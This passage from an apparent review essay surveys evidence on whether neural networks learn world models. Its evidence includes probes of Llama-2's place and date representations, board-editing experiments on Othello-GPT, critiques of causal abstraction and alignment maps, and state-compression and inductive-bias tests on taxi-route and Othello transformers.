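The model is emergent, because the next character doesn't reveal the writer's mood. It is also causal, as the experiment of fixing the neuron's value showed. (The values used were −1 and 1, although Li and colleagues give them as zero and one.) Control over sentiment was imperfect, since one of the "negative" reviews begins "Great little item." The model isn't causally complete, because sentiment doesn't determine the next character. And since all the evidence comes from reviews, it supports only a local world model.

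### Data that already contain a map

The learned condition is harder to meet than it seems. Li and colleagues give two cases where the data contain much more information about the world than one would expect.

The first is a theorem by Floris Takens. Suppose *n* numbers describe the full state of a system, and the state at each step determines the next. An observer records one number per step. Under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 consecutive recordings determine the full state, because there is a smooth one-to-one correspondence between the two. A swinging pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, so five consecutive readings of the angle are generally enough. If a network receives those readings and a probe finds the speed in its activations, the network may only have preserved information that was already in its input. But the correspondence need not be linear. If a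 linear probe can read the speed from the activations but not from the five readings, the network has converted the readings into a more useful form.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar lesson. Its transformers predicted sequences almost perfectly, within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible predictor (a nat is about 1.4 bits). A linear probe could read that predictor's beliefs from their activations with an R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) between 0.78 and 0.93. But the probe did not do reliably better on the trained transformers than on an untrained one, and the last four tokens alone matched the beliefs at least as well as the trained activations did.

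The second case is word co-occurrence, or how often words appear near each other. Places in the same region share neighbours, languages and weather, so their names appear near similar words. Researchers have long known that co-occurrence counts contain a rough map of the world. Li and colleagues caution that raw lists of counts are so long that a linear readout of almost anything exists, which follows from the counting example above. The more significant finding is that the map remains when researchers compress the counts into far fewer numbers.

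Karkada and colleagues explain how information about places and dates gets into a network. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>* be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and let *P<sub>i</sub>* and *P<sub>j</sub>* be the frequencies of each word. Simple word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, approximately capture the main patterns in log(*P<sub>ij</sub>* / *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*). If this quantity depends only on the distance between two places or dates, the components of the vectors are waves across the map or timeline, ordered from slowest to fastest. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a coordinate, as a Fourier series can approximate a straight line. They prove that, in an idealised case, the squared error shrinks roughly as *r*<sup>−1/*D*</sup>, where *r* is the number of components and *D* is 1 for a timeline or 2 for a map.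 They also found the predicted shapes in large language models.

### The maps in Llama-2

The best-known evidence in 2023 for world models in full-sized language models came from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict the place's coordinates or the person's year of death. On held-out names, the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for people, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. They described the results as "basic ingredients of a world model" but said that these representations were not themselves a dynamic causal world model.

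Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the main objection to their own result. A model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every town at its country's centre. To test this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted locations fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe put omitted countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a real map.

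They didn't test static word vectors on the same names. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did. He averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each name, which involves no processing in context at all. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places or people with the same name. These are the results for the held-out names that had such an entry:

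| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia entry vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 is clearly better than GloVe at locating places. But R² is a poor guide to whether it has a map, because guessing the average position of each place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, on the larger set of names that GloVe covers. Neither model had any real success at ordering people from the same century by when they died.

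Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probes' training data. For every representation, the probes then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This is strong evidence against a single pair of latitude and longitude directions that works across the globe, but weaker evidence against maps in general, since a network could represent position in some other form, and a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate a long way.

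Some of his results suggest that Llama-2 holds information about local geography that the word vectors lack. When he removed everything in its activations that linearly predicted the country, a new probe could still order places within countries, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and the entry vectors had an advantage because the right place or person was already identified for them.

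Llama-2's map may still meet the learned condition, which compares a network with its input. The input here is just a name, and the letters in "Glasgow" don't contain a latitude, so the model must have acquired it in training. Barenholtz shows that a much simpler system can acquire a good part of the same map from word associations. That makes a successful probe weaker evidence that a model has learned something beyond such associations, which is what Gurnee and Tegmark set out to test. But Barenholtz's result doesn't show that the information is absent from Llama-2 or unused. Gurnee and Tegmark found one neuron whose value affected the decade that the model predicted for a song, film or book.

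### What the definition leaves to judgement

The dispute over Llama-2 is hard to settle with Li and colleagues' definition because "the country a place is in" is also a simple description of the world. By that definition, a network that stored only countries would contain a world model of countries. The question of whether a network "has a world model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies φ<sub>1</sub>.

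Their requirement that φ<sub>1</sub> be simple is also hard to make precise. When the world is mathematically exact, as in arithmetic, researchers can use a standard class of simple functions. Otherwise, Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, though they admit that this class is vague. People understand "is grammatical" and "is socially toxic" but would struggle to define either exactly. Researchers can measure such a function by asking human labellers, but someone still has to choose the questions.

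The definition also sets no threshold for how closely the two sides of the equation must match. Li and colleagues say that what counts as a good approximation depends on context, and they find it reasonable that one earlier study claimed a world model from readouts that were far from perfect but significantly better than chance. They treat a partial match as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour, with rules of thumb perhaps explaining the rest. This is sensible, but two researchers could accept the same definition and the same R² of 0.8 and still disagree about whether the network has a world model. Because the definition leaves out actions, a network can meet every condition without being able to predict what any move would do.

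*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* gives a stricter definition. It assumes that hidden variables *z* generate the data *x* through an invertible function, *x* = ψ(*z*). A representation Φ learns the world model if Φ(*x*) = *T*(*z*) for every possible *z*, where *T* comes from a class of simple transformations. Li and colleagues let researchers choose one simplified aspect of the world, but this definition requires the network to recover all of *z*. Because ψ is invertible, the data must also determine *z* completely, which is a lot to assume about text, since a review, for example, doesn't determine everything about its writer's state of mind.

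The data alone can't identify the hidden variables in this definition. One can always transform *z* into independent variables that each follow a bell curve, rotate them, and transform them back. This gives a different set of variables that has the same distribution as *z* and fits the data equally well. To get around this problem, the paper assumes that the network finds the least complicated solution to its tasks. It treats all variables as binary and measures complexity by degree, roughly the largest number of variables that a function has to combine at once.

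Under these assumptions, a network with only one task gains nothing by recovering *z*, because solving the task directly is never more complicated. With many tasks, the network can reuse a shared representation. If the mix of tasks leans even slightly towards simple ones, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the least complicated solution recovers every variable in *z*, except for their order and signs. The theorem describes the ideal solution, which training might not find. The proof also assumes that a small share of tasks have outputs that include the hidden variables themselves, though the paper conjectures that this assumption can often be dropped. By Li and colleagues' standard, a world model that could be read from those outputs would not be emergent.

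## Does it help to show that the network uses the state?

It does. If researchers edit a decoded state and the network's output changes to match, that is evidence for a world model in the causal-state sense, which a probe alone can't provide. The standard example is Othello-GPT, discussed in earlier sections. But these tests depend on how researchers translate activations into states, and almost any network will pass if the translation is flexible enough.

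### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives the square chosen at each turn but not the discs' current colours, since a disc can flip many times in one game.

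Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a board. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned which moves are legal and nothing about strategy. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

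They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network. But the same kind of probe still got about 25% of squares wrong on the untrained network, which is evidence against this.

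In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely settled the matter by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out games, compared with 75.0% with the black and white labels. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game scored 61.8%.

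The labels matter because the players alternate. Suppose a direction in the activations is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours". A positive value then means a black piece on black's turns and a white piece on white's turns, so a probe for black has to multiply the value by whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The poor linear result of 2022 therefore came from the researchers' choice of description, φ<sub>1</sub> in the definition from the last section. Trying a second set of labels gives a claim another chance to succeed, but 99.6% accuracy on new games is too high to be luck.

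Part of that score is easy to get, since the probe was already 90.9% accurate at the earliest layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the readout with a board on which no disc ever flips. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that board and a perfect score, so it was reading the effects of flips as well as which squares were occupied. Other networks give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a one-layer version, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models learned very similar board features.

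### Editing the board

All of this supports only the decodable-state sense. To test whether the network used the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe reported a board with one disc changed. Each adjustment had the form

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited activations and partly restored the old board.

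When the edited board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure but made the edit more simply, by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

| Edit | Study | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
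|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, board no legal game can reach | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |

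This is strong evidence for a world model in the causal-state sense. The second row is especially convincing because the network can't have memorised what follows a position that never occurs.

These tests compared the edited network only with the unedited one. A stricter control would make an irrelevant edit. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) includes such a control for a network trained on taxi routes. Editing the taxi's position gave the right next move for the new position in 93.0% of cases, against 8.0% with random intersection features. The lack of this control matters less for the Othello tests, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for a particular board.

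In the terms of the last section, the board is causal but not causally complete, because it doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the board. This was also true when they required only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made each move legal. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet the edits after move 30 still worked, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

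The edits also don't show that the network has a model of the game's rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT to argue that a system can learn "a hidden internal model of the game rules and board state". The editing experiments support the part about the board. The closest evidence for the rules comes from *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. A score based on how far the activations shifted from one turn to the next, which requires no labelled examples, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

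These results show that whether a move broke the rules can be decoded. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work. Nanda and colleagues come a little closer to the dynamics sense by finding a direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board as it would be if that disc had not flipped. But the direction records a move that has already happened. None of these experiments shows that the network can compute the board that would follow from a possible next move.

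### A board computed by local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't update an internal board after every move, as a person following a game would, because each update would need at least one more layer. A full game has up to 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to compute the board afresh at each position from the list of moves and from partial results.

Researchers have found some of the rules it uses instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that activates when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the readout for B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who just moved. This is right when the disc on A4 has trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. It can be wrong when A4 trapped discs in another direction, so other parts of the network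 have to correct it. The rule also covers only one line of squares, so the same pattern one row down needs another rule.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules systematically by training small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board and the last move. In the layer where rules were most common, trees with at most four successive questions explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal.

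Singh and colleagues then tested the rules by ablation. For each of the 60 playable squares, they removed the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern. They compared target cases, where that pattern made the move legal, with control cases, where a different pattern did. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in the target cases and 0.031 in the control cases. When they left out 12 squares near the centre, where the method worked poorly, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of target cases and 0.76% of control cases. The rules are therefore partly specific to their patterns, but in most cases the move kept a good share of its probability, so other mechanisms must be involved, as Singh and colleagues say.

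Even if Othello-GPT computes the board state with only a bag of rules of thumb, it can still have a world model in the decodable-state and causal-state senses, because neither says how the network must compute the state. These rules also differ from the tic-tac-toe lookup table in the first section, because many rules contribute to one description of the board, which other neurons use to determine the legal moves. Changing one square in that description changes every move that depends on the square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that the directions for different squares are related, as one would expect if squares and colours are separate concepts.

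A collection of rules that yields the board can count as a model of the board, but it is weaker evidence for a model of how the game works. A short program for flipping discs works on every line of the board, whereas a network with separate rules for separate lines may have learned some rules better than others. Its errors should cluster in games where several of these rules fail together. If "world model" means a compact account of how boards change, the successful edits don't show that Othello-GPT has one.

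### Swapping one variable between two runs

The Othello edits change a state that researchers had already found with a probe. Causal abstraction is a more general framework that compares a network with a complete proposed algorithm. Researchers who use it claim that intervening on some part of the network has the same effects as intervening on the algorithm's named intermediate variables.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example a task whose input is two pairs of items. The answer is "true" if the items match within both pairs or within neither. One possible algorithm computes two variables, *L* for whether the first pair matches and *R* for whether the second does, and answers "true" if *L* = *R*.

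An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on a base input and a source input, then replaces one variable in the base run with its value from the source run:

| Run | Items | *L* | *R* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source | D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
| Base with *L* from the source | A, A, B, C | false | false | true |

Researchers then do the same to the network, copying whatever they think holds *L* from the source run into the base run. If the network now answers "true", the result supports the hypothesis that it implements the algorithm. Copying the source run's final answer would not produce "true", because both runs originally answered "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

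A network may spread *L* over many activations, so researchers need an alignment map, a reversible function φ that translates the activations *h* into a new list in which certain entries stand for *L* and others for *R*. To swap *L*, they compute φ(*h*) for both inputs, copy the entries for *L* from the source list to the base list, and use φ<sup>−1</sup> to turn the result back into activations. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, they train φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The original version allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

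### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without some limit on φ, the test is empty. Given any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the algorithm's answer. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- Distinct inputs keep distinct activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. They show that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
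- Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some list of activations there would produce it.

It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one (as texts can), that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

This works roughly because every input has its own activations, so φ can act as an enormous lookup table that identifies the input and puts the correct value of *L* in the list. After a swap, the list generally combines parts of two inputs in a way that no single input would produce. For such lists, the map does the algorithm's computation itself, because φ<sup>−1</sup> can return any activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The second assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

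The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. They used the indirect-object task, in which a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse.

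A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't even meet the theorem's last assumption, and the algorithm can't describe how they solve it. The two smallest models never learned the task, and after full training they matched the algorithm less well than they had with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

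Flexible maps didn't always succeed. On the task with two pairs, one proposed algorithm copied the first item and then computed the answer in one step. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute to their nonlinear maps being too small. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a search will find whatever researchers look for in practice. But a perfect score from a flexible map is not enough to show that a network implements an algorithm.

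### Three replies

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the indirect-object experiments, these maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, as they should in a good test. But some studies have found that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear test would miss. If a linear search fails, researchers can't tell whether the variable is absent or stored in another form. If they then try more flexible maps until one works, they again have several chances to succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general rule for choosing the map. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so even these may learn part of the task.

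Another reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. A lookup table would fail in the same way. However, their 100% scores also came from held-out sentences, which evidently were not different enough from the training sentences. Researchers therefore need to say in advance what kind of new input the map must handle, such as new sentences, names or sentence structures. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is part of the same move towards testing robustness and generalization.

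The remaining reply adds conditions on what counts as a representation. The map might recover *L* only because the map itself computes *L*, so one could require evidence that the network has made *L* available to its later layers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that causal abstraction is not very informative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Such a condition is hard to state precisely, and linearity alone is not enough.

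### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a linear map can pass a causal test by connecting two unrelated directions. One separates the inputs as the proposed variable should, and the other changes the output as the variable should. The network may never use the first to influence the second.

One thought experiment adds a neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), but nothing in the network reads it. Another direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Under the proposed algorithm, which is absurd, masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

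When a linear map is used to swap a single variable, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h<sub>b</sub>* + (*r* · (*h<sub>s</sub>* − *h<sub>b</sub>*)) *w*,

where *h<sub>b</sub>* and *h<sub>s</sub>* come from the base and source runs, *r* is the direction that the map reads and *w* is the direction that it writes to. For a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same.

Suppose the base sentence is about a man and has values (−1, −0.5) for gender and verb number, where a negative second value gives a singular verb. The source sentence is about a woman and has values (1, −0.5). If the map reads and writes halfway between the two directions, then *r* = *w* = (1, 1)/√2. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base values and gives (0, 0.5). The verb number is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The swap makes gender control the verb, even though the gender neuron isn't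 connected to anything.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a reversible linear map of this kind exists whenever the first direction separates the two classes of input cleanly enough and the second reliably controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they used a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on just two coordinates. With this, they made a subject's gender control verb number in the language model Pythia-1B, and a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control how Llama 3.1 8B rated its sentiment. On new sentences, the swap in Llama made the target rating about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

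Nobody would propose either mechanism, but researchers had taken the other main example seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one because 7 + 4 is more than 9. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that Llama might compute a carry variable too. Rotations did not find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map did, and swapping its value changed the sum by 10, as expected.

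Further tests suggest that the map had connected unrelated directions. Removing the two dimensions it used left Llama's accuracy on these sums at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. This is a small drop if addition depends on that variable, although other parts of the network might have compensated. A more convincing test used new maps, trained to make the same carry information change the sum by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9. Each worked at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying has nothing to do with adding 7, so success at adding 10 is poor evidence that the model carries. Llama may still compute a carry variable in some other form.

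The Othello results are less exposed to this problem. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map to produce the output they are looking for. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, then used the same directions to edit it. They could still choose the strength of the edit and the layers, but they did not fit the directions to the moves. Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn that a probe's direction might also control some unrelated output by coincidence. For Othello-GPT, that coincidence would have to occur for many squares and give almost exactly the legal moves each time.

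## Must a world model predict what happens next, and how is that tested?

A world model must predict what happens next only if the term means a model of dynamics, which the editing experiments on Othello-GPT did not test. Researchers test for this ability by checking whether a network's outputs stay consistent over many moves, seeing what it learns from a few new examples, or comparing its internal predictions with what actually happens. Networks that pass weaker tests often fail these, though a poor model of dynamics is not the only possible reason.

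### When two histories lead to the same state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with a finite number of states, such as board games and street maps, in which each legal move leads from one state to another. The network receives a history (the list of moves so far) and predicts the next move.

Their metrics come from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about such systems. Call two histories *s* and *t* equivalent if, for every continuation *x*,

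*sx* is legal if and only if *tx* is legal,

where *sx* means *s* followed by *x*. By the theorem, the smallest system that produces exactly the legal sequences has one state for each group of equivalent histories. A state therefore contains everything about the past that affects which futures are possible, and nothing else.

In a simple example, a walker starts on square 1 of a line of three squares. It can move left, right or stay where it is, but it is not allowed to step off either end.

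| Square | Two histories that end there | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "stay"; "right, left" | stay, right |
| 2 | "right"; "right, right, left" | left, stay, right |
| 3 | "right, right"; "right, right, stay" | left, stay |

A common test of a network's world model is whether its top prediction is legal. A network that always predicts "stay" would score 100% on this test without any information about where the walker is. Vafa and colleagues replace it with two requirements:

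- Compression. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. If it accepts another "right" after only one of them, it has made a compression error.
- Distinction. Squares 2 and 3 have different futures, and the network should accept different continuations for them. "Right" is legal only from square 2. "Left, left" is legal only from square 3, but its first step is legal from both, so a test of single moves would miss this difference.

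The network that always predicts "stay" makes no compression errors, because it accepts the same continuations after every history, but it fails the distinction test completely. A network that treated every history as a separate case would pass the distinction test but make compression errors.

Networks give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above 1%. To score compression, they take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one, and check whether it accepts each of them after the other. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of 0. To score distinction, they look at the continuations that first separate two different states. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the network also separates, and precision is the share of the network's separating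 continuations that are correct.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a network has recovered the whole system if, after every history, the next moves it accepts are exactly the legal ones. But a network can be nearly always right about the next move and still be far from recovering the system. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A network that picked columns at random, without tracking the discs, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

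### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned New York taxi journeys into sequences that give the start, the destination and the compass direction of each turn. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

| Training routes | Top move legal | Intersection decoded by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
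|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks perform very well on the older tests. The first found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when two histories had reached the same intersection with the same destination, it usually failed to accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk network scored 100% on compression when the continuations were one move long and 50% when they ran for the full journey.

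Detours exposed the same weakness. At each turn, Vafa and colleagues had a set chance of replacing the network's move with a random legal one. The shortest-route network produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour, and 8% with a 10% chance. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour and 74% with a 75% chance. That 74% fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal move the network ranked lowest.

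They also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true street map.

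The compression score is strict because a pair fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations disagrees. If 2.3% of continuations disagreed for every pair, about half of the pairs would fail, since 0.977<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.50. Vafa and colleagues report that the results did not depend much on the number of samples, which suggests that more than 2.3% of continuations disagreed in the pairs that failed. Even so, a score of 0.50 does not mean that the network gets half of Manhattan wrong.

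### A good map used unreliably

*World Modeling in Transformers* re-examined the same networks in 2026 and found almost the same compression scores (0.10, 0.05 and 0.52), but it disputes the explanation for the random-walk network's score. The researchers edited the taxi's position and also tested whether the network represents the streets connecting the intersections.

The researchers added the direction for one intersection to the activations, fed in a legal move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. Out of more than 4,500 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This is better evidence for the dynamics sense than anything from Othello-GPT, because the network updates an edited state in response to a move. But the researchers had to supply that move, so the test doesn't show that the network works out where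 several possible moves would lead before it picks one.

If the map is good, the illegal turns must have another cause. The network represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space, so the directions overlap. Rides that were already long but still far from their destination were rare in training, and on these rides the signal for the current intersection weakened. Another intersection's direction could then become the strongest and make an illegal turn likely. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

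Results on the compression test depended heavily on the rest of the journey. The researchers decoded the final intersection for both histories in 146 pairs and were correct every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. So most of the failures probably came from errors later in the route, rather than from a failure to represent both histories as ending in the same place. However, strengthening the position signal raised the original score only from 0.52 to 0.69.

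The original conclusion is much better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. In the first of these, only 12.7% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk network. Both networks' top predictions were nearly perfect, so other tests were needed to distinguish them.

Other researchers have used the taxi benchmark to compare training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next move, and reports a compression score of 0.71, the highest of the methods it compares. *World Modeling in Transformers* found a smaller benefit from this method, with a score of 0.556 against 0.523 for an ordinary network of the same size. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* found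 that training a network to predict several moves at once improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision, which can happen when a network that merges equivalent histories also merges some that differ.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same metrics to two Othello networks. The one trained on random legal games, the Othello-GPT of the last section, scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.65 and 0.27 on the distinction measures. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5%. As with the taxis, a network learned more about the rules from random play than from skilled play, presumably because experts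 reach few of the possible positions.

They also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. A state here is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression score, from Qwen 1.5 110B, was 0.53. These scores are for language models available in 2024 and don't show how current ones would perform.

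All these metrics use only outputs, so in principle a huge table of legal continuations could get a perfect score. A high score is therefore evidence that a network's behaviour fits the dynamics of its world, but researchers need to examine the network's internals to find out how.

### Using the state to learn something new

A physicist who understands gravity can apply it to problems other than predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a test called the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. Unlike the probes discussed so far, this test retrains the network itself.

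In the three-square world, the test would give each square a label of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then train the network further on a few histories with the labels of their final squares. A network that extrapolates from the walker's position should give the same label to every history that ends on the same square. Let *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) be the label that the network gives to history *x* after training on a small dataset *D*. The test measures two probabilities, averaged over many such datasets:

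- respecting state: *P*(*m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) = *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*′)) when *x* and *x*′ lead to the same state
- distinguishing state: *P*(*m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*′)) when they lead to different states

Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that a perfect learner gets 1, because even a perfect learner would give two different states the same label half the time.

They trained an Othello transformer this way on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. It scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with random initial weights, which had never learned the game, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play had apparently not led the network to extrapolate from the board.

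But in another experiment, they trained both kinds of transformer to predict whether black or white had more discs. The one that had already learned Othello reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%, so learning the game had clearly given it useful information about the board. This result and the editing experiments make it hard to read the low scores as evidence that the network lacks a representation of the board. The scores show that the board alone doesn't determine how the network generalizes from a few examples.

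Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. The Othello transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the two boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

Their best-known result concerns planets. A transformer learned to predict positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law

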